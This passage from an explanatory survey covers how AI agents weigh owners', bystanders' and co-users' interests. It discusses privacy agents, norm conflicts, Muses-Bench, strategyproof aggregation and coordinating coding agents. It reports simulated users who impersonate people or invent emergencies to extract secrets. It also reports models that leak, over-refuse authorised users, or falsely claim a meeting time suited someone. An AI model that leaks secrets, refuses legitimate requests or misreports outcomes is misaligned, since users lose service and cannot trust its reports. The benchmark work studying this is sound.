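| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 + 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 + 2 + 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The agent rescales the total and the largest single loss so that each runs from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and then combines them:

score = k × (rescaled total) + (1 − k) × (rescaled largest loss)

The lowest score is best. The number k, which is 0.5 in this example, sets how much the group's total counts compared with the largest loss. Sharing only with Grace scores lowest, and with these numbers it remains best while k is below 0.75. If two options score almost the same, the agent may choose either, unless one is best on both of the other measures.

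Ajmeri and colleagues describe the second measure as the worst-case regret of an individual, but the formula finds the largest loss on a single *value*. Across all his values, Frank loses 5 if he shares only with Grace, which is more than the 4 that Harold loses if Frank shares with everyone. A rule that minimized the worst-off person's loss would not have chosen sharing only with Grace. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides a person's interests. If the designer had merged Frank's pleasure and recognition into one value with a weight of 4, the largest loss would have been 4 for every option, and the agent would have shared with everyone because that option has the smallest total loss. The measure therefore gives a bystander with one strong wish an advantage over an owner with several milder ones.

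### Fifty-eight students and 580 simulated agents

To test the design, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about sharing their location in eight situations, including a graduation, a night hike, a hurricane and a visit to a drug rehabilitation centre. The students chose whether to share with everyone, friends, companions or no one. They answered once without further information and once after reading which values each choice would serve.

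The researchers then simulated 580 people with these preferences, who moved between the eight places and met one another. Each run had 2,000 steps. The researchers compared societies whose agents followed four different rules.

| Rule | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Owner's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive choice | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
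| Most common preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here means 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. Elessar helped mainly by halving the worst result, while the average rose by only 2% compared with the majority rule. The simulation scored each person's experience as a whole, so Elessar's rule helped the worst-off in practice even though its formula works value by value. When most people were relaxed about privacy, the majority rule had a slightly higher average (1.387 against 1.383), but Elessar still had the best worst case.

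Always choosing the most private option did worst on all three measures. People sometimes want others to know where they are, for instance during a hurricane, so an agent cannot protect bystanders simply by sharing as little as possible.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The agents knew their companions' preferences, which a real phone would have to estimate. The researchers also assumed that a person's experience gets worse the further the agent's choice is from what that person prefers, which favors an agent that seeks a compromise between people's preferences.

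### Agents that learn to consider others

Elessar's agents calculate each decision from a fixed formula. Later work builds a concern for others into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) presents RAWL·E, an agent whose ethics module uses maximin to judge how its behaviour affects others. In two simulated harvesting scenarios, the agents learned norms that helped the least advantaged. Their societies had higher welfare, fairness and robustness than societies without the module, and Woodgate also reports that more cooperative norms emerged.

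Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) introduced PriENE, which combines several ethical principles, in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*. After each action, the agent checks whether the group's total well-being rose, whether the worst-off member is better off, and whether people's well-being is closer to the average. Each check produces approval, disapproval or neither. The agent averages the three results and adds the average to its ordinary reward, so it learns from both its own success and its effect on others.

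Suppose three agents have 5, 3 and 0 berries, each berry adds equally to well-being, and the richest agent gives one berry to the poorest. The total stays at 8, the smallest share rises from 0 to 1, and the group becomes more equal. If approval counts as 1, the giver gets a bonus of ⅔.

Woodgate and Ajmeri tested this in a simulation where each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can eat the berries or throw them to one another. The researchers compared PriENE with purely selfish agents and with agents that add only one principle to their own reward.

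| Agents | Inequality | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Largest sum | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Worst-off first (maximin) | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Equal shares | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE came first or second on all four measures. Woodgate and Ajmeri point out that it beat each principle on that principle's own goal. For example, it achieved a higher total than agents that pursue the largest sum. But maximin had the highest total, and equal shares helped the poorest agent most. Compared with selfish agents, maximin raised the total by 15% but barely helped the poorest (2.09 against 2.06). Woodgate's earlier heating simulation had a similar pattern.

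So the principle a designer puts into the reward is a poor predictor of how agents behave after training. However, these results are preliminary averages without significance tests, and the difference in inequality between PriENE and equal shares is only 0.01. It is also much easier to count berries than to measure an aunt's privacy. Woodgate acknowledges that the scenarios are abstract and warns that building one moral doctrine into an AI system may impose it on people who reject it.

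### Does a considerate agent betray its owner?

In Times Square, Frank's agent picks the option in which Frank bears every measured loss. An agent that gave away its owner's money like this in a negotiation would be disloyal. But a buyer usually has someone bargaining for them, and nobody represents Harold when Frank's agent decides what to post.

Whether the choice is a betrayal depends partly on whose rule the agent follows. Murukannaiah and colleagues use the term *ethical posture* for how an agent responds to the preferences of people it affects, and they treat it as part of what the agent knows about its user. If Frank wants to respect his uncle Harold's wishes, an agent that posts the photo anyway betrays Frank. In that case, Frank's payoffs should already include his concern for Harold, so an agent that also adds Harold's losses counts them twice. If the manufacturer chose k and never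 told Frank, he has good reason to object.

The simulation, in which everyone is sometimes an owner and sometimes a bystander, suggests another reply. People did better on average when all agents were considerate than when all served only their owners, so someone who did not know which role they would have next would choose the considerate society. However, each person might do better still with a selfish agent among considerate ones, which would make the choice of agent a social dilemma too. The experiment did not include mixed societies. Ajmeri and colleagues concede that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, call this partly unavoidable and suggest adding sanctions or guilt. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe guilt as something an agent builds up, on its user's behalf, when it goes against the preferences of people it affects. An agent that anticipates guilt may avoid such actions.

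Sometimes the owner has a stronger claim than the bystanders. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, who is visually impaired and puts safety above privacy when he travels. His agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. A rule that always protected the privacy of bystanders in those pictures would put Charlie at risk. When he travels with Dave, a trusted friend, the agent doesn't need to share pictures, so the conflict doesn't arise.

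The simplest solution is often to ask for consent, which can make an otherwise intrusive action legitimate. Murukannaiah and colleagues think AI researchers have neglected consent. They also doubt that surveys reveal what people value, because answers to hypothetical moral questions predict real behaviour poorly. They would rather have agents learn from what people do. The drawback for bystanders is that this requires observing them, so Frank's phone would have to watch Hope to learn how much she dislikes being watched.

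### When norms conflict

Bystanders can also express their wishes as norms, as Harold did, but norms can contradict each other. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, distinguish three types of conflict, which these instructions from Grace to Frank illustrate:

- **Direct:** "Share your location when you travel" and, later, "Don't share your location at night." On a night journey, both apply to the same action.
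- **Indirect:** "Don't share photos of the house" and, later, "Send the plumber a photo of the kitchen." The second action is a special case of the first.
- **Intersecting:** "Post a photo of the party" and "Don't post photos of Hope." Both apply to a party photo with Hope in it, but neither rule includes the other.

Designers usually resolve such conflicts with three rules borrowed from law, which give priority to the more recent norm, the more specific norm, or the norm from the higher authority. The recency rule settles the direct conflict, so Frank stops sharing at night. In the indirect conflict, the recency and specificity rules both favour sending the plumber the photo.

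Olson and colleagues argue that a norm should not take priority just because it is more specific. In the intersecting example, Frank can obey both instructions by posting a party photo without Hope, so there is no conflict to resolve. When norms do contradict each other, they argue that the more recent one should take priority. If Grace asked for the kitchen photo last week and today says not to share any photos of the house, they infer that she has changed her mind. A rule that always favoured the more specific norm would have Frank send the kitchen photo anyway.

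This makes sense for one person's instructions over time, but less so for a written code. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, repeats an example from the philosopher John Horty, with one rule against eating with your fingers and another requiring you to eat asparagus with your fingers. Nobody knows which rule came first or who made it, so the only way to choose between them is by which is more specific.

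None of the three rules offers bystanders much protection. Frank is the only person with authority over his agent, so favouring the higher authority puts him first. The recency rule favours whoever spoke last, and the specificity rule favours whoever made the most detailed demand. Olson and colleagues prove their results for norms from a single source and leave merging different people's norms to future work.

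### Changing the norms

If agents keep running into the same conflict, the norm itself may be the problem. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, by Ajmeri and colleagues, defines this equilibrium as a state in which a system's norms align with its members' values. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, someone may still gain by breaking a norm. The paper's examples of misalignment include a pandemic rule that remains in force after the pandemic ends, and a lung patient whose colleagues do not wear masks.

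They propose two ways to restore alignment. An organisation can revise its norms, or its members can reflect on their values and perhaps rank them differently. One broken norm may mean nothing, but a pattern of violations or complaints suggests a mismatch between norms and values. There may be a mismatch even under full compliance, if people obey only because they fear sanctions. On Frank's location-sharing service, repeated complaints from people in Hope's position might lead the operator to replace "share unless your companion objects" with "ask your companion first".

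The second route is risky for bystanders, because the mismatch would also disappear if Hope came to care less about privacy. Ajmeri and colleagues want people to stay involved in such reflection and warn against undermining their autonomy. The paper is a research agenda, with no experiments and no formula for misalignment yet. One open problem it lists is at what point misalignment should trigger a revision.

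*Social laws* are a more precise tool, removing some of the actions available to agents so that the whole system has some desirable property. Researchers used to assume that agents would obey. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026), a designer instead pays agents to give up actions. Each agent privately knows what a restriction costs it, and the designer knows only how likely each cost is. The designer puts a value on the properties it wants, asks every agent for its cost, and chooses the law with the best balance of value and cost, after adjusting the costs for the extra payment needed to get honest reports.

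Suppose a platform values a ban on tagging Hope at 10, and the ban costs Frank anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability. The mechanism doubles the cost Frank reports and adopts the ban if the result is at most 10, which means he reported 5 or less. It then pays him 5, whatever cost he reported. Frank has no reason to lie, because his report affects only whether the ban is adopted at that price, and he wants it adopted whenever his true cost is below 5. If there are several actions, then for each one the designer buys, it pays the agent the highest cost the agent could have reported and still sold that action.

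Wu and colleagues prove that no other truthful and voluntary mechanism gives the designer a higher expected profit. But maximizing profit doesn't always maximize welfare. In the example, the ban is always worth more than it costs, yet the platform adopts it only half the time. The platform earns 2.5 on average, and together it and Frank gain 3.75. If the platform always paid Frank 10, they would gain 5 together, but the platform would keep nothing.

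The mechanism also assumes that each action an agent gives up is an equal loss to it, so losing the right to post from a bar would count as much for Frank as losing the right to post from his own graduation. Finding the best law is computationally very hard, so Wu and colleagues use general-purpose optimisation software to do it.

Hope takes no part in this bargain. Her privacy counts only as far as the platform includes it in its 10, and Frank receives the money for not exposing her. She would be better off with a rule that required her consent, but Frank might not accept it voluntarily.

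## A group that shares one assistant or one workspace

Hope couldn't instruct Frank's agent. People who share an assistant can all instruct it, but it can't obey everyone when their wishes conflict. A household, team or firm can use one agent for everybody, like the single thermostat in the shared house, but that agent has to weigh the members' wishes against each other. Or it can give each member a separate agent and let the agents work on the same object, such as a calendar, a contract or a computer program. Each agent can then act for one person, but the agents have to reach an agreement.

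### One agent, several people's wishes

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the shared agent's task as choosing the action a that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(S, Π)

- Uᵢ is how good the action is for user i. It covers whether the user's task gets done, whether their privacy stays intact and whether they like the result.
- Cᵢ is the user's private context, such as their background, preferences and secrets.
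- pᵢ is the user's level of authority, which the agent can always see.
- wᵢ is the user's weight, which is zero or more. Someone outside the model has to supply it.
- S is the information that users have shared with the agent, and Π is a written policy. Together they determine F, the set of actions open to the agent.

The policy can contain precedence rules, which stop the agent from satisfying a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting request, and access rules, which stop it from revealing one user's information to people who have no right to it. Under the weights, a large enough benefit to other users can outweigh a loss to someone with a low weight, but no benefit can justify breaking the policy.

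Suppose three housemates want 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each loses one point for every degree between the room and their favourite temperature. With equal weights, the agent chooses 20, and they lose 2, 0 and 5 points, or 7 in total. If the third housemate has a weight of 3 and the others have 1, the agent chooses 25, because the weighted loss is 7 + 5 = 12 at 25 degrees and 2 + 3 × 5 = 17 at 20 degrees. If the landlord's policy forbids anything above 22, the agent chooses 22 instead, and raising the third housemate's weight to 100 doesn't change that.

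The formula doesn't say who should set the weights or how the agent finds out what people want.

### How well 26 models follow rules about whom to favour

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench to test language models as shared agents in an office. They fixed the weights, utilities and policy of every scenario in advance, so, as they point out, the benchmark tests whether a model follows given rules, not whether it can work out how to weigh people's preferences.

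In the *instruction-following* scenario, the model receives requests from 2 to 10 users at once, and higher authority takes precedence. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. In 304 cases, the model has to list the requests it accepts. Its score is

F₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) ÷ (all requests accepted + all valid requests)

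If four requests are valid and the model accepts five, including three of the valid ones, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.67. Another 1,298 cases test whether the model carries out the right instructions, using requirements that a program can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

In the *access-control* scenario, the model guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of who may see it. Another language model plays the users, some of whom falsely claim to be authorised, invent emergencies or pretend to be someone else. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing secret, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for. Yang and colleagues ran 216 cases with different attacks and message formats.

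In the *meeting* scenario, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant. People state their availability at the start in half of the 216 cases, and the model has to ask for it in the rest.

The table shows the range across all 26 models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The medians are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the right requests | 14.8 (Llama 3 8B) | 79.4 | 97.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
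| Carrying out instructions | 29.8 (Llama 3 8B) | 80.1 | 93.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Privacy | 77.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 92.3 | 100 (GPT-5.2) |
| Utility for authorised users | 54.9 (GPT-5 Nano) | 76.5 | 97.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Scheduling meetings | 22.9 (Llama 3 70B) | 50.8 | 80.1 (GLM-5.3) |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best average (90.5), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (87.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (85.6).

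Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest privacy score and the highest utility score. GPT-5.2 never leaked, but served only 61% of authorised users. GLM-5.3 did well on both, scoring 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility. Some models refuse too much, while others resist probing and still follow legitimate requests, as Li and Shi also found with agents that serve one principal.

A model that passed one check could still reveal a secret later. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed a secret session ID while still insisting that it couldn't give the user access to the vault.

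Most models also carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94.2% to 86.8% and GLM-5.3's from 94.2% to 91.2%. To test whether having several users caused the drop, Yang and colleagues gave four older models only the most senior users' requests, one at a time. Accuracy rose for Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o-mini, fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and barely changed for GPT-5.2. So having to choose between people doesn't fully explain the lower scores.

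The evidence is clearer for meetings. When a single organiser spoke for everyone and the calendars stayed the same, the four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Success rates fell as the number of participants grew from 2 to 20. A shared agent apparently has trouble tracking who said what, even when the scheduling problem is the same.

All the users were simulated, and success at scheduling fell by 3 to 28 points when Yang and colleagues replaced the model playing them with a weaker one. They also had to put every user's messages into a single "user" role, because the chat interfaces had no separate roles for different people. Human raters gave a sample of 60 access and meeting cases an average plausibility score of 4.2 out of 5.

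Yang and colleagues don't recommend ranking people by seniority. In one test, they gave the most junior job title the highest authority and explained that authority came from owning the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on job titles instead of the stated rule. The other three models' accuracy barely changed.

### Why housemates exaggerate

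A shared house usually has no one in charge, so its agent has to ask the housemates what they want. Suppose three housemates want 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the agent sets the thermostat to the average of their requests. If they are honest, it chooses (18 + 20 + 25) ÷ 3 = 21. But the third housemate can get 25 by requesting 37, since (18 + 20 + 37) ÷ 3 = 25. The first housemate could then request −3, which would bring the average down to 18.

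Limiting the requests stops this escalation, but it doesn't make people honest. If the thermostat accepts only requests from 16 to 30 degrees, the only Nash equilibrium is for the housemates to request 16, 16 and 30, which sets the room to 20.7 degrees. The third housemate is slightly colder than if everyone had been honest, and the agent has learned little about what anyone wants.

The agent could instead use the *median*, the middle request when the requests are sorted. Honest requests of 18, 20 and 25 give 20. If the third housemate requests 37, the median is still 20. That housemate can change the result only by requesting less than 20, which makes the room even colder. Similarly, the first housemate can only make it warmer, and the second already has their favourite temperature. Nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others request. Rules with this property are called *strategyproof*.

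The weighted-sum formula can produce either the median or the average. With equal weights, minimising the total distance from people's favourite temperatures gives the median, as in the earlier example. Minimising the total of the squared distances gives the average, because large distances count for much more once squared. The choice of utility function therefore also determines whether people have a reason to exaggerate.

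The median ignores how strongly people feel. It would stay at 20 even if the third housemate became ill in any room below 24 degrees. The agent could make an exception for illness, but that would give people a reason to claim to be ill. A guest sleeping on the sofa gets no vote and is in the same position as Hope.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the median to training AI models on several people's preferences. The algorithm estimates how much each person values each feature of a response, then takes the median for each feature separately. The method is only approximately strategyproof because the estimates contain errors and the algorithm chooses cautiously among the values consistent with those estimates.

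### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

The median works because of a special feature of temperature. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no similar rule exists for group decisions in general. Their theorem covers any rule that turns people's rankings of the options into one choice, doesn't use chance and accepts every possible ranking. If at least three options can win, there are only two possibilities:

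- One person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite of the options that can win.
- Somebody can sometimes get a better result by giving a false ranking.

The median avoids this because the housemates' preferences are *single-peaked*. Each housemate has a favourite temperature and likes the room less the further the temperature moves from it in either direction. This rules out many rankings. For example, nobody who likes 25 degrees best would prefer 18 to 20.

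The guarantee no longer holds if somebody does have such a ranking. Suppose the third housemate owns an electric heater that switches on only below 19 degrees. They like 25 best, but prefer 18 to 20, because at 18 the heater keeps their room warm. If they honestly request 25, the median is 20. If they request 18 instead, the median is 18, so they do better by lying.

Temperatures lie on a line, but films, holidays and job candidates usually don't, so the theorem applies to most of what a group might ask an assistant to choose. Using chance helps only a little. The agent could draw a name each evening and set the room to that person's favourite temperature, which gives everybody a reason to be honest. But on a third of evenings the room would be at 25 degrees, which two of the three people find far too hot. Gibbard showed in 1978 that all strategyproof lotteries are, roughly, mixtures of rules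 in which one person chooses and rules with only two possible outcomes.

Payments between the housemates are another way to encourage honesty, if people are able and willing to pay.

### Making people live with what they ask for

An agent can learn what people want from what they do as well as from what they say. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to help a person whose payoffs it doesn't know. They share a goal, so the person has every reason to teach the robot honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that helps several people. The robot tries to maximise a measure of the group's welfare, such as the sum of payoffs, but each person cares only about their own payoff and so may try to mislead it.

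The robot watches each person perform a task, infers what they value and then acts. One common learning method makes its behaviour match the average of all the demonstrations, as measured by features such as how much time people spend in each kind of place. This has the same weakness as the averaging thermostat. In a later paper on the same games, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a strategic person should demonstrate something as close as possible to

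N × (what they want the robot to do) − (sum of the other people's demonstrations)

where N is the number of people. For the third housemate, this is 3 × 25 − (18 + 20) = 37. Voting theorists have sometimes hoped that finding the best lie would be too hard in practice, but a computer can find this one quickly.

Fickinger and colleagues compare this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from users. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, and they faced no consequences for their extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where sending the same messages would have had consequences.

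Their *collegial* mechanism uses such consequences. People obtain a large part of their reward through their own work, and the robot learns by watching them do it. Each person's total payoff is then

β × (value of their own demonstration to them) + (value of the robot's behaviour to them)

where β is how much the demonstration matters compared with what the robot does later. Suppose each housemate first spends some time alone in the house, sets the thermostat and lives with the result. The agent then uses the average of their settings when all three are at home. To claim a preference for 37 degrees, the third housemate would have to sit in a room at 37 degrees. If discomfort is proportional to the distance from 25, each degree of exaggeration costs β while they are alone and gains them ⅓ of a degree later. Honesty is therefore best if β is more than ⅓.

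Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version. If payoffs are whole numbers no greater than M and β is greater than M, everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, whatever rule the robot uses to combine the demonstrations. A lie costs at least one unit of a person's own reward, which β turns into more than M, and it can never gain them more than M. (The paper sets M as the limit for a single step. For demonstrations with many steps, this argument requires M to limit the total.)

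Small lies are harder to prevent. When payoffs can take any value, β has to exceed M ÷ γ, where γ is the smallest amount by which any option falls short of someone's favourite. On a continuous scale, γ can be close to zero, which makes the required β very large. For example, if the third housemate's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 25, setting the thermostat slightly too high adds almost no discomfort. With β = 1 and the other housemates honest, the third housemate's best setting is 26.2, which is still much closer to the truth than 37.

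Fickinger and colleagues also calculated the benefit for a vote among three people with three options. The option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. If the other two vote for your second and third choices, an honest vote leads to a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to you on average. Voting for your second choice is better if it is worth more than 1/3 to you, which is true for 1/3 of all possible sets of values. If voters also have to live with the option they vote for, and this matters as much to them as the group's decision (β = 1), that share falls to 1/9.

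The mechanism's guarantee is limited because the proof requires β to be large, which means that people must care much more about their own demonstrations than about anything the robot does afterwards. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the robot's actions matter more to them.

Even when people demonstrate their preferences honestly, the robot may also miss the best compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it because each prefers another option. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot should carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that people move on to their second and third choices and reveal their whole ranking. The robot then chooses at random, favouring options that people picked early. In the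 worst case, the best possible total exceeds the robot's average total by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

### One agent each in the same codebase

Many programmers already use the alternative design, with their own coding agents working on the same software. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, using 155 pairs of programming requests they created. In one pair, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of sorting it in descending order. Both requests change the same line of code. A good programmer could satisfy both, but simply combining two separate solutions fails.

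The 85 pairs like this are called *contradictory*. In the other 70, called *complementary*, the two pieces of code have to work together. They can fail to if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other agent's code expects a dictionary. The table shows how often the final program satisfied both people when the agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

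| Design | Contradictory requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The separate agents usually completed their own tasks, but the combined program often served only one person. Three open-weight models showed a similar gap. Telling an agent that another one existed made little difference. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more resources. The agents generally discussed the right things, but they read messages too late, didn't read them at all, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

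*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark, found the same pattern in 652 tasks. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate.

These results favour a shared agent, but its advantage is probably smaller in ordinary projects, because Mediratta and colleagues left out pairs of requests that don't affect each other. In the experiments, both people could always get what they wanted, so the results measure how well agents coordinate. They don't show which design would be better when people's wishes conflict, as with housemates who want 18 and 25 degrees.

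Mediratta and colleagues don't think a shared agent is realistic for large projects. Someone would have to collect thousands of people's requests before work could begin, which would cause delays and create a single point of failure. Having agents take turns worked in about half of their cases, but with 100 agents, each would have to wait for 99 others.

### How MPAC handles conflicting plans

*MPAC* is a protocol designed for this situation, with rules for the messages that agents exchange. In MPAC, a session is *multi-principal* if at least two independent principals each have at least one agent and no principal has authority over another's agents, so no boss can settle every dispute. The agents may also have different goals, and some may have reasons to misreport what they are doing.

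A program called the coordinator receives the agents' messages and puts all changes in a single order. The protocol has five layers:

| Layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Session | Agents identify themselves and receive roles |
| Intent | Agents announce what they plan to change |
| Operation | Agents propose changes or record the ones they have made |
| Conflict | The coordinator reports clashes, and agents accept or dispute them |
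| Governance | People or agents with the necessary authority settle disputes |

In one demonstration, two engineers, Alice and Bob, each had an agent working on the same web application. Alice's agent announced that it would fix a security flaw in two files. Bob's announced that it would tidy up three files, including those two. Each announcement listed the goal, files, priority and expiry time, so the coordinator could detect the overlap before either agent changed anything. It sent both agents a conflict report, and they separately concluded that the security fix should go first.

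Every change also includes a fingerprint of the files before and after. When Bob's agent tried to submit work based on the old files, the coordinator rejected it, and the agent had to start again from Alice's version. A session can also require the coordinator to approve each change before it takes effect. The protocol's designers recommend this when different organisations work together.

If two agents dispute a conflict, either can escalate it to an arbiter, who may be a person or another agent. Before escalation, only the owners of the work or an arbiter can settle the dispute. If nobody settles it in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed part of the shared object and rejects further changes to it.

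For the main measurement, three Claude agents reviewed a change to three connected parts of a program, once the traditional way and once with MPAC. In the traditional review, they worked one after another while people passed on questions.

| Time in seconds | One after another | With MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Agents deciding what to do | 63.1 | 57.1 |
| Waiting, clarifying and redoing work | 68.7 | 3.0 |
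| Start to finish | 131.8 | 27.4 |

The first two rows add up the time of all three agents. The agents worked at the same time under MPAC, so the total duration is shorter than this sum. The review was 4.8 times as fast, and coordination took 96% less time.

This was a single run, as the paper acknowledges, and it changed two things at once by adding a protocol and letting the agents work simultaneously. Agents that work simultaneously would finish sooner even without a protocol. Mediratta and colleagues' results show that the harder problem is producing something that satisfies everybody, but the MPAC comparison doesn't report the quality of the reviews. The coordinator finds conflicts by checking whether agents have announced plans for the same files. It would detect two agents changing the same line, but could easily miss the conflict between the list and the dictionary if they were in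 different files.

The demonstrations also included a family planning a five-day trip. The father's agent wanted to camp and the mother's wanted a small hotel on the same night, so the agents compromised on one night of each. All of these agents used Claude models. Agents from different developers may disagree about what compromise is fair, as Stastny and colleagues found with agents that had learned separately.

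### Privacy, accountability and deadlock

A shared agent is a greater risk to privacy, because it may hold everyone's secrets and has to decide in every conversation which ones it can use. The median privacy score in Muses-Bench was about 92, so the typical model leaked to roughly one in 12 unauthorised users, which is a poor record for an assistant that handles salaries. Yang and colleagues recommend an access check outside the model, which could keep secret data from it until the check has confirmed who is asking.

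With separate agents, each person's secrets can stay with their own agent, but the agents have to reveal something to coordinate. An agent that announces a plan to spend $220 on a hotel gives everyone information about the mother's budget, and it may reveal more if it has to justify its position. MPAC's coordinator also keeps a record of what the agents send, so people need to trust whoever runs it. Li and Shi's tests suggest that a personal agent may leak under pressure too, though it holds only one person's secrets.

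Separate agents also make it easier to tell who was responsible for a decision. MPAC links each change to a principal and records what information the agent had at the time. If a shared agent ignores someone, it may be unclear whether it misunderstood them, followed its weights or gave way to a more forceful user. Yang and colleagues therefore want authority to come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, and users to be able to contest decisions. But a complete record doesn't always identify someone to blame. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiments, each agent could do what its principal had asked, pass its own tests and still contribute to a program that didn't work.

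A shared agent is less likely to get stuck. As long as the policy permits at least one action, the agent can choose the permitted action with the highest weighted sum. But it may announce an agreement that doesn't exist. In one Muses-Bench case, a participant, Rupert, said he could meet only at 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. Llama 3 70B scheduled the meeting for 10:30 and claimed that the time suited him.

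Separate agents can disagree indefinitely. MPAC's freeze prevents them from overwriting each other's work, but it also favours whoever prefers the current state. If the thermostat is at 18 degrees when a dispute starts, the first housemate can keep it there by rejecting every proposal until time runs out. An arbiter can prevent this, but the principals have to agree on one in advance, and the arbiter then has to decide how much each person's wishes should count, as a shared agent would have had to do at the start. The coordinator is also a single point of failure, because if it stops working, no agent is allowed to change the shared object until it recovers.

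A group that shares a thermostat can combine the two designs. Each housemate's own agent learns their favourite temperature and sends only that number to a simple controller, which sets the thermostat to the median. This method always produces a result, and the housemates' reasons are never sent to the controller. If preferences are single-peaked, it also gives no agent a reason to lie. Wishes about a computer program or a family holiday have no obvious median, so a group that shares one of those still needs somebody to decide whose wishes come first.

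## People who set their agents' behaviour in advance

Someone has to decide whose wishes an agent will put first, usually before it meets other agents. A car owner picks a setting from a menu, a firm writes instructions, or a manufacturer fixes the behaviour at the factory. These people are playing an earlier game, in which each chooses a setting and the payoffs depend on how the agents later treat one another. Ana and Ben faced a two-person version of this game when choosing between flexible and rigid heating agents.

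### Whom a driverless car should protect

The best-known case is a driverless car that is about to hit several pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving into a wall, which would kill its passenger. Suppose a million people own driverless cars and walk equally often. Each owner chooses between a car that minimises deaths and one that always protects its passenger. Once a year, on average, one of the cars can save either its only passenger or ten pedestrians, but not both. The table shows your yearly risk of dying this way, in chances per million.

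| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car minimises deaths** | 1 | 11 |
| **Your car protects you** | 0 | 10 |

A car that protects its passenger lowers your risk by 1 whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses such a car, everyone's risk is 10 instead of 1. The structure is many-to-many because each owner is also a bystander to all the other cars. It is a social dilemma only for people who both ride and walk, since someone who never walks would be safest if every car protected its passenger.

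Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about autonomous vehicles in six online surveys. *Science* published the paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, in 2016.

| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved, and more did when it would save more people |
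| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative rides with you? | Protective car 50, minimising car 19 |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
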